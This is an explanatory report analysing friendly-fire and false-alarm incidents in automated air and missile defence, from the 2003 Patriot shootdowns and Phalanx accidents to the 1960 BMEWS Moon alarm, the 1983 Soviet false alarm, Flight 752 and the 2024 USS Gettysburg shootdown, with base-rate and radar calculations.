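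The one-minute and ten-second figures probably refer to different periods. The minute could run from the appearance of the missile symbol to the last moment at which the battery could still defend itself, and the ten seconds could be a shorter period within it, perhaps the time the crew actually took. This fits the British board's view that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting could have helped only if the crew still had time left when they fired, as a crew trained to engage early might. But Hawley may have been speaking loosely, because he gives his figure while discussing how little time ballistic missiles allow, and the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

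How much time the crews had affects which remedies could have worked. A minute may be long enough to radio another unit about a track, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the track's speed and height.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot battery

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Defense Science Board says the pilot believed the battery was hostile. The missile was an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, the same type of weapon that the battery that shot down the Tornado thought it was firing at.

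Pilots' fear of Patriot may have contributed. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the military historian Benjamin Lambeth as writing that many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. The F/A-18 pilot who died nine days later had written to his mother about keeping clear of the batteries.

 That detail comes from Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a report by a Texas television journalist who had traveled with a Patriot battalion.

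### An order to get ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before Patriot fired. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby, Hawley wrote in 2017. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back from the Karbala area to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's finding that one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the soldiers at all three posts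 more confident. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the batteries used the same kind of equipment and could make the same error.

Accounts of the launch differ. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's finding that the center needed to launch quickly and violated proper procedures by ordering the threatened battery to "launch status". This suggests that the center meant to fire. Hawley says the tactical director, the officer in charge of the center, only wanted the launchers prepared, but had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a third account, taken from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which the Patriot system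 recommended firing and an operator approved without checking the information he had.

Hawley's version is the most detailed, and his team had read documents from the official inquiries. Riggs's unnamed sources described nearly the same sequence in 2004. If Hawley's version is right, nobody at the center deliberately decided to shoot, and because of the precaution adopted after the first accident, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

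An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. Navy officials told White's father that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after White reported seeing them launch, so White and anyone who might have saved him had very little time to act. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

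According to Riggs's sources, the crew could have opened a page of data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had more time and held fire to examine the data, despite orders to launch. These details need some caution because Riggs wrote in one passage that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile and in another that it had appeared as a ballistic missile, and both official inquiries contradict him.

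### False tracks and Postol's hypothesis

Central Command did not explain why two batteries mistook a jet for a much faster missile. In 2007 Hawley, too, described the accident as a misclassified aircraft. Ten years later he gave a different account, in which Patriot had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. On this account, the interceptor's own radar seeker looked for the missile near the predicted meeting point and found White's jet instead.

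False tracks had appeared before the shootdowns. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait react to what appeared on their screens as an incoming missile, until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told him they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. They had never seen such tracks before coming to Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem, but the units in Kuwait had not heard about it. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, confirms that Patriot sites across the region did not share reports of anomalies. It also says that units had worked out "on the fly" how to fit their defenses together with those of other Patriot battalions.

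Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism in 2004. A radar finds an object's distance by timing an echo, halving the time because the pulse travels out and back. Suppose a second Patriot radar nearby is working in the same mode, and its pulse also bounces off the aircraft toward the first radar. If that pulse arrives a time τ after the first radar's own echo, the first radar may mistake it for another of its own echoes and place a second object farther away by

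extra distance = c · τ / 2,

where c is the speed of light. The delay depends on when the two radars transmit and how far each is from the aircraft. In the example that Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, gives, τ is 0.1 milliseconds, which puts the ghost 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. Because the radar is looking upward, the ghost also appears higher. At certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, Postol calculated, its height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review adds a further step in his hypothesis, in which the system matched the ghosts with real aircraft nearby.

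The hypothesis fits the crowded conditions in Kuwait and the later attribution to interference. But Postol had to estimate where the batteries were, and Hawley does not specify the kind of interference. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so investigators may not have been able to settle the question either. The near miss involving the second F/A-18 is harder for the hypothesis to explain, because a ghost that moved like a missile should still have looked like one when the officers checked its speed, unless it had disappeared or changed by then. The hypothesis is also not needed to explain the Tornado shootdown, since the Tornado was a real aircraft whose descent met the criteria for a missile.

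### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found three broader weaknesses behind the accidents. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes did not share tracks nearly as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's largely automatic protocol, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile.

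These figures allow a rough calculation of what the base rate does to precision. Two false engagements in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,500, or 0.005 percent. But Patriot engaged only nine real threats, so

precision = 9 / (9 + 2) = 82%.

Hawley's 2007 report calls the remaining 18 percent an unacceptable fratricide rate for Patriot. Both percentages are based on the same two accidents, but one is calculated per flight and the other per engagement.

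To see what would happen with a different mix, let N be the number of friendly flights for each real missile and e the chance of a false engagement per flight. If Patriot engages every real missile, then

precision = 1 / (1 + e · N).

Holding e at 1 in 20,500 gives the following results.

| Friendly flights per real missile | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 99.5% |
| 4,556 (Iraq, 2003) | 82% |
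| 41,000 | 33% |

With one friendly flight per missile, a system with exactly the same error rate would look almost perfect.

At a constant error rate, 41,000 friendly flights would produce two false engagements however many missiles Iraq fired, so the calculation does not mean that the shortage of Iraqi missiles killed three airmen. The shortage did reduce the benefit of automatic fire. Automatic fire that might save a base from hundreds of missiles could be worth some risk to friendly aircraft, but that case is much weaker when only nine missiles need stopping.

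The constant error rate is also a strong assumption. In a heavy attack, crews would have less time to examine each track and more reason to believe a missile warning, so they might shoot at a larger share of friendly aircraft. If interference between Patriot radars caused the false tracks, the rate would depend on how many radars were operating and how close together they were. The rate could also fall if commanders kept friendly aircraft away from the batteries during a barrage. Commanders changed how the batteries operated during the war, so the two accidents did not happen under identical conditions.

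The measured rate of 1 in 20,500 flights is also uncertain because it is based on only two accidents. If they were independent, a standard 95 percent interval would run from about 1 in 170,000 flights to 1 in 5,700, corresponding to precision between 97 and 55 percent. They may not have been independent, since one faulty setting or source of interference can affect many aircraft. Flights are also a crude measure of exposure, because some aircraft never came near a battery, while several batteries may have tracked others repeatedly. The Defense Science Board thought the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, which would make the error rate per sighting far lower than the rate per flight.

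Nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were correct, but the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. Combining all 11 engagements also hides this difference. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it supports the British board's complaint about the criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

### The changes that followed

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, made the most drastic change right after the F/A-18 accident. It took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required them to get specific permission for every engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. The restriction was never tested, since no more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the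 authority to fire.

An Army lessons-learned briefing soon recommended relying more on procedural identification, which uses airspace rules, because electronic identification had shown "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also called for safe return corridors and repairs to Mode 4. Such rules can help only if the batteries know and use them. The Tornado was shot down even though it had kept to its prescribed speed and height.

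The senior British officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controlling unit after takeoff and have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The warning would have addressed the Tornado crew's problem, because they could not follow the procedure for a failed transponder without knowing that theirs had failed.

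The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists upgrades that include satellite radios for battalion command centers and better software for identifying, classifying and matching tracks. The Army also worked on a new battalion post, the Fire Coordination Center, modeled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser. The center would take over firing decisions from the two operators in a battery's truck if it could give its staff a better picture of the airspace without taking too long. A 2006 test of the new arrangements still produced friendly-fire incidents.

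The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements and to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. Hawley reports that the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But the Army did not make the training much longer.

The rules for firing modes also changed. A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The manual-mode rule therefore protects a friendly jet only if Patriot has classified it as an aircraft. In 2003 its computers reported one jet as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

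## What else have automated defenses mistaken for an attack?

Patriot sorts its tracks into types and labels them friend or enemy before anyone fires. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships at the last moment, does neither. Its two radars, one for searching and one for tracking, measure an object's direction and distance and how fast that distance is shrinking. The gun's computer then checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed lies between preset limits, and whether it is on a path that would hit the ship or could turn onto one. For an object at distance r, flying at an angle θ off the straight line to the ship,

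miss distance = r · sin θ,

so something 2,000 meters away and 5 degrees off the line would pass about 170 meters from the gun. A missile could easily correct for that, so the computer can't safely ignore it.

None of these measurements depends on who owns the object. Phalanx sends no IFF challenge, and a friendly jet flying low and fast toward the ship can meet every condition a missile would. The designers left identification out because the gun is effective only to roughly a mile, which a missile flying near the speed of sound covers in five or six seconds. People therefore have to do the identifying beforehand, by deciding when to put the gun in automatic mode and keeping friendly aircraft away from it.

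The computer also doesn't account for what is behind the target. It tracks the gun's rounds in flight and corrects the aim, but rounds that miss keep going. Crews can block the gun from firing in certain directions so that it doesn't hit its own ship, but those directions are fixed and don't change as other ships move.

### Three accidents with Phalanx

On October 11, 1989, during a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia, objects from the Phalanx gun on the cargo ship USS El Paso struck the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator and injuring another sailor. The Navy did not at first say what the objects were. In the usual account, which rests on press reports and later retellings, the gun had already hit a target drone and fired again as the drone fell toward the sea, with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. A falling drone can still be approaching the ship, so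 it may have still counted as a live threat under the gun's rules.

The second accident happened on February 25, 1991, while the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces in the Gulf War. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibers that reflects radar and draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Most had lost so much energy that they bounced off, and although one went through thin metal and a guest cabin, nobody was hurt.

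The U.S. Department of Defense says the burst happened during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi anti-ship missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. Another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably coming. By this account, Missouri launched its chaff in response to a false alarm, and Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

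The Pentagon account calls the burst a malfunction but identifies no fault. Chaff slows to wind speed soon after launch, so a gun that ignores slow objects should not have fired at it, which supports the idea of a fault. But if the chaff was still moving fast, or the crew had set a low minimum speed for targets, the gun may have worked as designed.

In the third case, the gun hit a U.S. Navy A-6 attack plane on June 4, 1996. The plane was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The destroyer's crew aimed at the plane instead of the target, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both fliers ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up. The incident was first blamed on a mechanical failure and later on human error.

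Press accounts differ on the length of the tow cable, which affects how easy the mistake was to make. U.S. officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the plane, while a Japanese defense official said 100 meters. At the plane's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 23 seconds behind on the long cable and just over half a second behind on the short one. With the long cable, the plane would have crossed the gun's whole effective range before the target entered it, so the crew only had to wait. With the short one, the crew had to distinguish two objects flying close together.

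| Case | Firing mode | Fired at | Damage | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Not stated | A drone, reportedly already falling | One officer killed, one sailor injured | Navy statements to the press |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | Chaff | About four hits, no injuries | U.S. Department of Defense |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Not stated | The towing aircraft | Aircraft lost, two fliers slightly injured | The War Zone |

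The Jarrett case is the only one in which the gun clearly selected the target itself, although somebody had chosen to leave it in automatic mode near other ships. On the Yugiri, the crew selected the wrong object. In the El Paso case, people chose the drone as a target, but the gun probably selected it the second time. In the El Paso and Jarrett cases, the ship that was hit was in the path of rounds fired at something else, and nobody had mistaken it for an enemy.

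The Navy later fitted Phalanx with infrared and video cameras that show an operator what the gun is aimed at, which would have addressed the Yugiri crew's mistake. In automatic mode, the cameras help only if somebody is watching and has time to intervene.

### The Moon as a missile attack

Radars that warn of nuclear attack give people more time to think than Phalanx does, and they don't fire anything themselves. The United States built the first of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radars in Greenland, at Thule, to give at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles over the Arctic. Each of the four fixed antennas at Thule was 400 feet wide and sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. The computer would estimate where a rising missile was going from the points where it crossed the two beams.

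On October 5, 1960, days after the radar went into service, the Moon rose in front of it. According to Ray's declassified official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest level at the time.

The radar could detect missiles about 2,500 nautical miles away, and an echo from that distance returns in 31 thousandths of a second. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out dozens of further pulses, and a computer that matches each echo with the latest pulse will put the Moon far too close:

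apparent distance = true distance − n · (c · T / 2),

where c is the speed of light, T is the time between pulses, and n is the number of pulses sent since the one that produced the echo. If T was 31 thousandths of a second, n would have been about 80. The official histories don't spell out this step, but it follows from how such a radar measures distance. The mistake resembles the one Postol later proposed for Patriot, in which a radar takes another radar's pulse for its own echo.

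An echo from so far away also has to be strong enough to detect. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, and the Moon is about 83 times farther away than the edge of the radar's range, which weakens its echo by a factor of almost 50 million. But the Moon is so large that, if it reflects about 7 percent of the radio energy that reaches it, its echo would still be roughly 10,000 times stronger than that of a one-square-meter object at the edge of the radar's range. This rough estimate shows why a radar built to find small warheads could easily detect the Moon.

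Few earlier radars could have had this problem. DDR&E (1961), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, noted that getting any echo from the Moon had seemed remarkable only a few years before. According to Ray, the Air Force's 1957 requirement for BMEWS called for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the Moon. The planners may not have considered that their new transmitters would be powerful enough for the Moon's echoes to matter.

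NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. A ballistic missile has to land somewhere, and the system was built mainly to estimate where and when. The Moon also moved too slowly to be a missile. It entered the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one, whereas a missile's entire flight from the Soviet Union would last 33 to 46 minutes. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, also treated the alarm as false, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues.

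Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* puts the number of missiles at almost 1,000 and says officers dismissed the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

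Neither official history mentions any of this. The omission doesn't prove it false, since Ray was writing for the command that took over the radar and had little reason to dwell on a panic. But Today I Found Out wrongly sets the scene in NORAD's underground headquarters at Cheyenne Mountain. In 1960, NORAD was still working in a three-story building at an air base.

Thule had also opened without a tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms by following suspicious objects. The Air Force had left it out of the first phase to save money, and builders did not finish it until July 1961. In the meantime, engineers found a permanent way to keep the Moon's echoes out of the computer. Then electrical interference from passing vehicles and test equipment caused more false alarms. These appeared in only one fan, so NORAD's staff could dismiss them fairly easily.

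Satellites were harder to dismiss because they and their fragments crossed both radar fans, as missiles would. When the Air Force wrote its requirement in November 1957, only two artificial satellites had reached orbit. By 1961, enough objects were in orbit to cause repeated alarms at Thule and at a second radar in Alaska, until engineers modified both sites that July. Better analysis could have predicted the Moon's effect, since the Moon was already there when the system was designed, but satellite traffic grew while the system was being built.

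### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning center south of Moscow received an alarm that the United States had launched a missile. The system then reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to judge whether the satellite warnings were real.

The satellites detected the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Clouds also reflect infrared from the Sun, so the designers had the satellites view the American missile fields at a very shallow angle. At that angle, sunlight reflected from a low cloud passed through a lot of air, which absorbed most of it, while a rising missile soon climbed above most of the air.

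In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed how this arrangement probably failed. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometers up. A line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the Air Force kept nuclear missiles, would have continued almost exactly to the Sun. They think there were high clouds above the base. A cloud normally scatters sunlight in all directions, so a satellite receives only a little of it. But when the Sun is low and directly ahead, a cloud can reflect light forward, as a wet road does when it dazzles a driver at sunset. The clouds' height would also have left less air above them to absorb the reflection.

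The shallow viewing angle, which was supposed to remove sunlight, made the mirror effect possible. The alignment occurs only around the equinox, and the system had been part of the Soviet command network for less than a year. Different clouds lit up one after another, which would explain why the system reported several launches.

Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, though a later change to the system supports it. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup. The two satellites viewed Montana from very different angles, so sunlight could not dazzle both at once.

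The evidence for what happened in the warning center is weaker. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that there are almost no documents on Soviet incidents of this kind, so the available sources are memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. According to these sources, Petrov checked for visual confirmation of a launch, concluded that the alarm was false and reported this to a higher command center.

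His main reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radar evidence could not have helped at first, because missiles from Montana would have come into view only several minutes later. The argument from numbers was available immediately. Put as a calculation, it is

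odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × P(five launches given attack) / P(five launches given fault).

Petrov expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so he thought one was very unlikely to appear as only five launches. A fault that reported exactly five might also be rare, but it was much more plausible. This reasoning depended on his view of American plans, which no satellite could measure. If the United States had intended to begin with a small strike, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. The Vincennes crew also interpreted their evidence based on what they expected an enemy to do, and this led them to the wrong conclusion.

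Podvig agrees that such an alarm could have started the chain of decisions leading to a Soviet strike, but he is more cautious than people who say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. After a confirmed alarm, the political and military leaders would have held a conference call and could then have issued a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to send a launch order. The General Staff would normally have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders gave the launch order. Petrov's decision stopped the alarm early, but even if he had confirmed it, several other people would also have had to mistake it for a real attack before anyone launched a missile.

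### Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops. It expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defenses on their highest alert and stationed mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but it did not close the airspace over the city. At 6:12 a.m., Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran's main international airport. An Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps launcher fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard.

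Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, then admitted shooting it down by mistake. Its final report, published in March 2021, blamed the launcher's operator. The fullest independent examination is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by officials who also had access to classified intelligence.

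The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and can reach targets about 12 to 16 kilometers away. By Iran's account, the crew moved it 100 meters at 04:54 and failed to realign it, leaving its sense of north wrong by 105 degrees. Every object would then have appeared in the wrong direction:

displayed direction = true direction + 105°.

The airliner was flying roughly northwest, or 315 degrees. Adding the 105-degree misalignment gives 420, or 60 degrees on the compass, so the plane would have appeared to be flying northeast, toward Tehran from the direction of Iraq. According to Binnie (2020), Iran's earlier report put the misalignment at 107 degrees and gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees in the text and 56 on a map. Those figures make sense if they describe the plane's apparent heading, since an object at either bearing from the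 launcher would have been northeast of the launcher.

Iran says the operator detected the airliner at 06:13:56 and took it for a threat. He tried to report it to his coordination center at 06:14:19, but the message did not get through. He fired without permission at 06:14:39 and again 30 seconds later. The first launch came 43 seconds after he detected the airliner and 20 seconds after he tried to report it. A Revolutionary Guard general had said earlier that the operator had only ten seconds to decide. As with the Tornado in 2003, the ten-second figure may describe only the last part of the process.

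A misalignment rotates the whole picture but does not change an object's speed or height. The operator's equipment could detect changes in height, although the Canadian team did not know how precisely. The airliner was climbing, which an incoming cruise missile would not normally do so close to its target. Iran has not explained how the operator weighed this evidence. The general said that the air-defense network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and told its units to be vigilant. The United States had not launched any, so these false warnings may have led the operator to expect one.

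The airliner's transponder was working, but the launcher may have been unable to use it. Some Russian identification friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment sends its requests on a different radio band from the one civil transponders use. Global Affairs Canada could not establish what equipment this launcher carried. The launcher may also have had a television camera that could pick up the plane's flashing lights, though this would have been harder in the dark and near the horizon.

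The Canadian team accepted that the launcher was probably misaligned but doubted Iran's explanation of when and how. The launcher would probably have driven the 100 meters under its own power, and a short drive does not usually require realignment. A launcher is more likely to lose its alignment when a trailer carries it to a new site with its power off. The team could not confirm that this had happened, but the launcher had arrived around midnight. If the error dated from then, it went uncorrected for about six hours.

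During those hours, nine other flights had left the same airport, four of them between 05:00 and 05:39. Iran says the launcher was on standby until 06:07. If so, Flight 752 was the first departure it could have detected, which would explain why it had not fired at the others. But that would mean the crew left its radar off for more than an hour while on the highest alert and expecting an American attack, which the Canadian team found hard to believe.

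The team's own explanation is that the launcher was operating, and that the operator very likely asked his commanders about the earlier flights. They would have told him that these were airliners, and should have noticed that he was reporting them in the wrong direction. If communications then failed, the operator had no one to correct him. This is plausible, but it depends on conversations for which the team gives no direct evidence. Iran has not released the launcher's recorders, so neither version can be checked against them.

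Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Iran's investigators belonged to its transport ministry and did not examine the military's conduct beyond the operator's actions. Canada was seeking reparations, and its team had no access to the launcher or its crew, or to the crash site before workers cleared it with bulldozers. Still, the Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission, and no evidence that anyone planned the attack. The two sides mainly disagree over whether the operator's errors are enough to explain the attack.

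Canada's argument that they are not is persuasive even if Iran's whole timeline is true. Iran had rated the risk of mistaking a departing airliner for an enemy as "low", and it protected such flights only by requiring military approval before takeoff. Flight 752 had that approval, so one part of the military knew an airliner was about to leave. Iran has never shown that this information reached the launcher's crew, or explained what the crew was supposed to do if it lost contact with the people who had it.

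### What had changed

The input caused the false alarms at Thule and from the Soviet satellites. Each sensor detected real energy, but from a source its designers had not allowed for. In both cases an independent fact exposed the error. The Moon had no impact point, and five missiles were too few to make sense as an attack. A second sensor could also help if it lacked the first one's weakness, as the later Soviet satellite over the Atlantic did.

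With Phalanx, the surroundings mattered more. Drones and chaff were familiar objects, and the gun's measurements of them may have been accurate. The danger was that another ship was close behind the target, which better measurements of the target would not have revealed. The Yugiri case fits this pattern less well, because the exercise went much as planned until the crew picked the wrong object. But the exercise had put a friendly plane and a legitimate target on the same path, and the gun had no way to tell them apart.

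In the case of Flight 752, Iran had put the launcher dangerously close to a busy airport, and the launcher's calibration may also have changed because of a misalignment. A faulty clock caused a similar problem for a Patriot battery in 1991, making it look for an incoming missile in the wrong part of the sky. Whether or not any of these cases count as distribution shift, a calibration error can make an ordinary airliner look like an ordinary attacker, so a search for strange-looking tracks might find nothing. The error is easier to find by checking the display against something whose position is already known, and operators could have used the scheduled flights from Tehran's airport for this all night.

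## Why did a modernized Aegis cruiser shoot at its own side's aircraft in 2024?

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two U.S. Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two aviators ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the area.

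The Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025). The ship and the jets also had the newer Mode 5 IFF. The Navy's 152-page investigation, overseen by Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, found the accident entirely avoidable, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy released the report on December 4, 2025, after blacking out names, punishments and many of the conclusions.

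### From detection to launch

Most of the times below come from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's study of the investigation. They are in Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

| Time, December 21 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters take off from the Truman to defend the ships |
| 17:11 | An E-2D radar plane takes off |
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, its data link |
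| 18:17 | Other jets leave to attack targets in Yemen |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | The attacking jets report dropping their weapons; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 21:51 | The last of the attacking jets has landed |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | It announces an engagement and fires |
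| About 40 seconds later | It fires at the second track |

The crew had good reason to expect missiles. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, a U.S. official told reporters the Truman's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. The Houthis had also responded to the American attack sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

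But the tracks did not look much like cruise missiles. Shukla puts the first jet at 300 knots and 2,000 feet, and the second at 5,000 feet, five miles behind. Most anti-ship cruise missiles fly faster than that and approach their targets just above the waves. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* repeats a post attributed to the first pilot giving a height of 17,000 feet. The lower figure is more likely for a jet that had already checked in with the carrier to land, but neither height suggests a missile about to hit a ship. The jets' course was less useful for telling them apart from missiles, since a landing jet and an attacking missile both fly toward the carrier.

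The first jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone, until it turned toward them. Both jets had switched off their electronic warfare equipment for landing. The second crew saw the first jet hit, turned on their afterburners and considered ejecting. The missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet, about five seconds after its motor burned out. It would have been losing speed by then, which may have saved them. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

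### Why the jets appeared as "unknown"

The Gettysburg had several ways to recognize the jets as American, and something had gone wrong with each of them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found intermittent faults in the most important one, IFF. Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and IFF information failed to attach to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). CEC is a network that combines radar measurements from ships and aircraft so that they can all follow the same object. If the link between IFF and CEC fails, a jet can reply correctly and still appear on the ship's screens as unidentified.

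According to Shukla, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the accident. There were five in the last five hours, and nobody reported them to the strike group, whose commander had ordered every ship to keep its IFF fully working. Shukla calls these failures "casualties" and quotes a Navy definition of the word that covers only faults a crew cannot fix within 48 hours. Eleven such faults a day is hard to believe, so the crew probably used the word more loosely in the log, for faults that cleared after a reset. That may also be why they treated the failures as a nuisance and did not report them.

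Link 16 should have provided a second way to identify the jets. Each aircraft on the link broadcasts its own position and identity in a message called a PPLI. The long outage had ended more than two hours before the shooting, so it cannot be the only reason the jets were unidentified. But investigators also listed a PPLI problem among the cruiser's defects, and the link had been dropping out for weeks.

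The Gettysburg's radar coverage was also reduced because a helicopter was coming in to land, and a cruiser has to shut off part of its main radar to avoid harming a nearby helicopter. The crew restored coverage only shortly before they fired. The radar on the E-2D overhead was having problems too. If the ship had tracked the two aircraft continuously from takeoff, the crew would have had a history for each one. Instead, both appeared at 23:23 as new objects close to the ships.

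Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a fuller account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its findings. Eyer wrote that one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. When the radar found the jet again, somebody labeled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer blamed Aegis software that was delaying Mode 5 replies, PPLI and electronic warfare reports.

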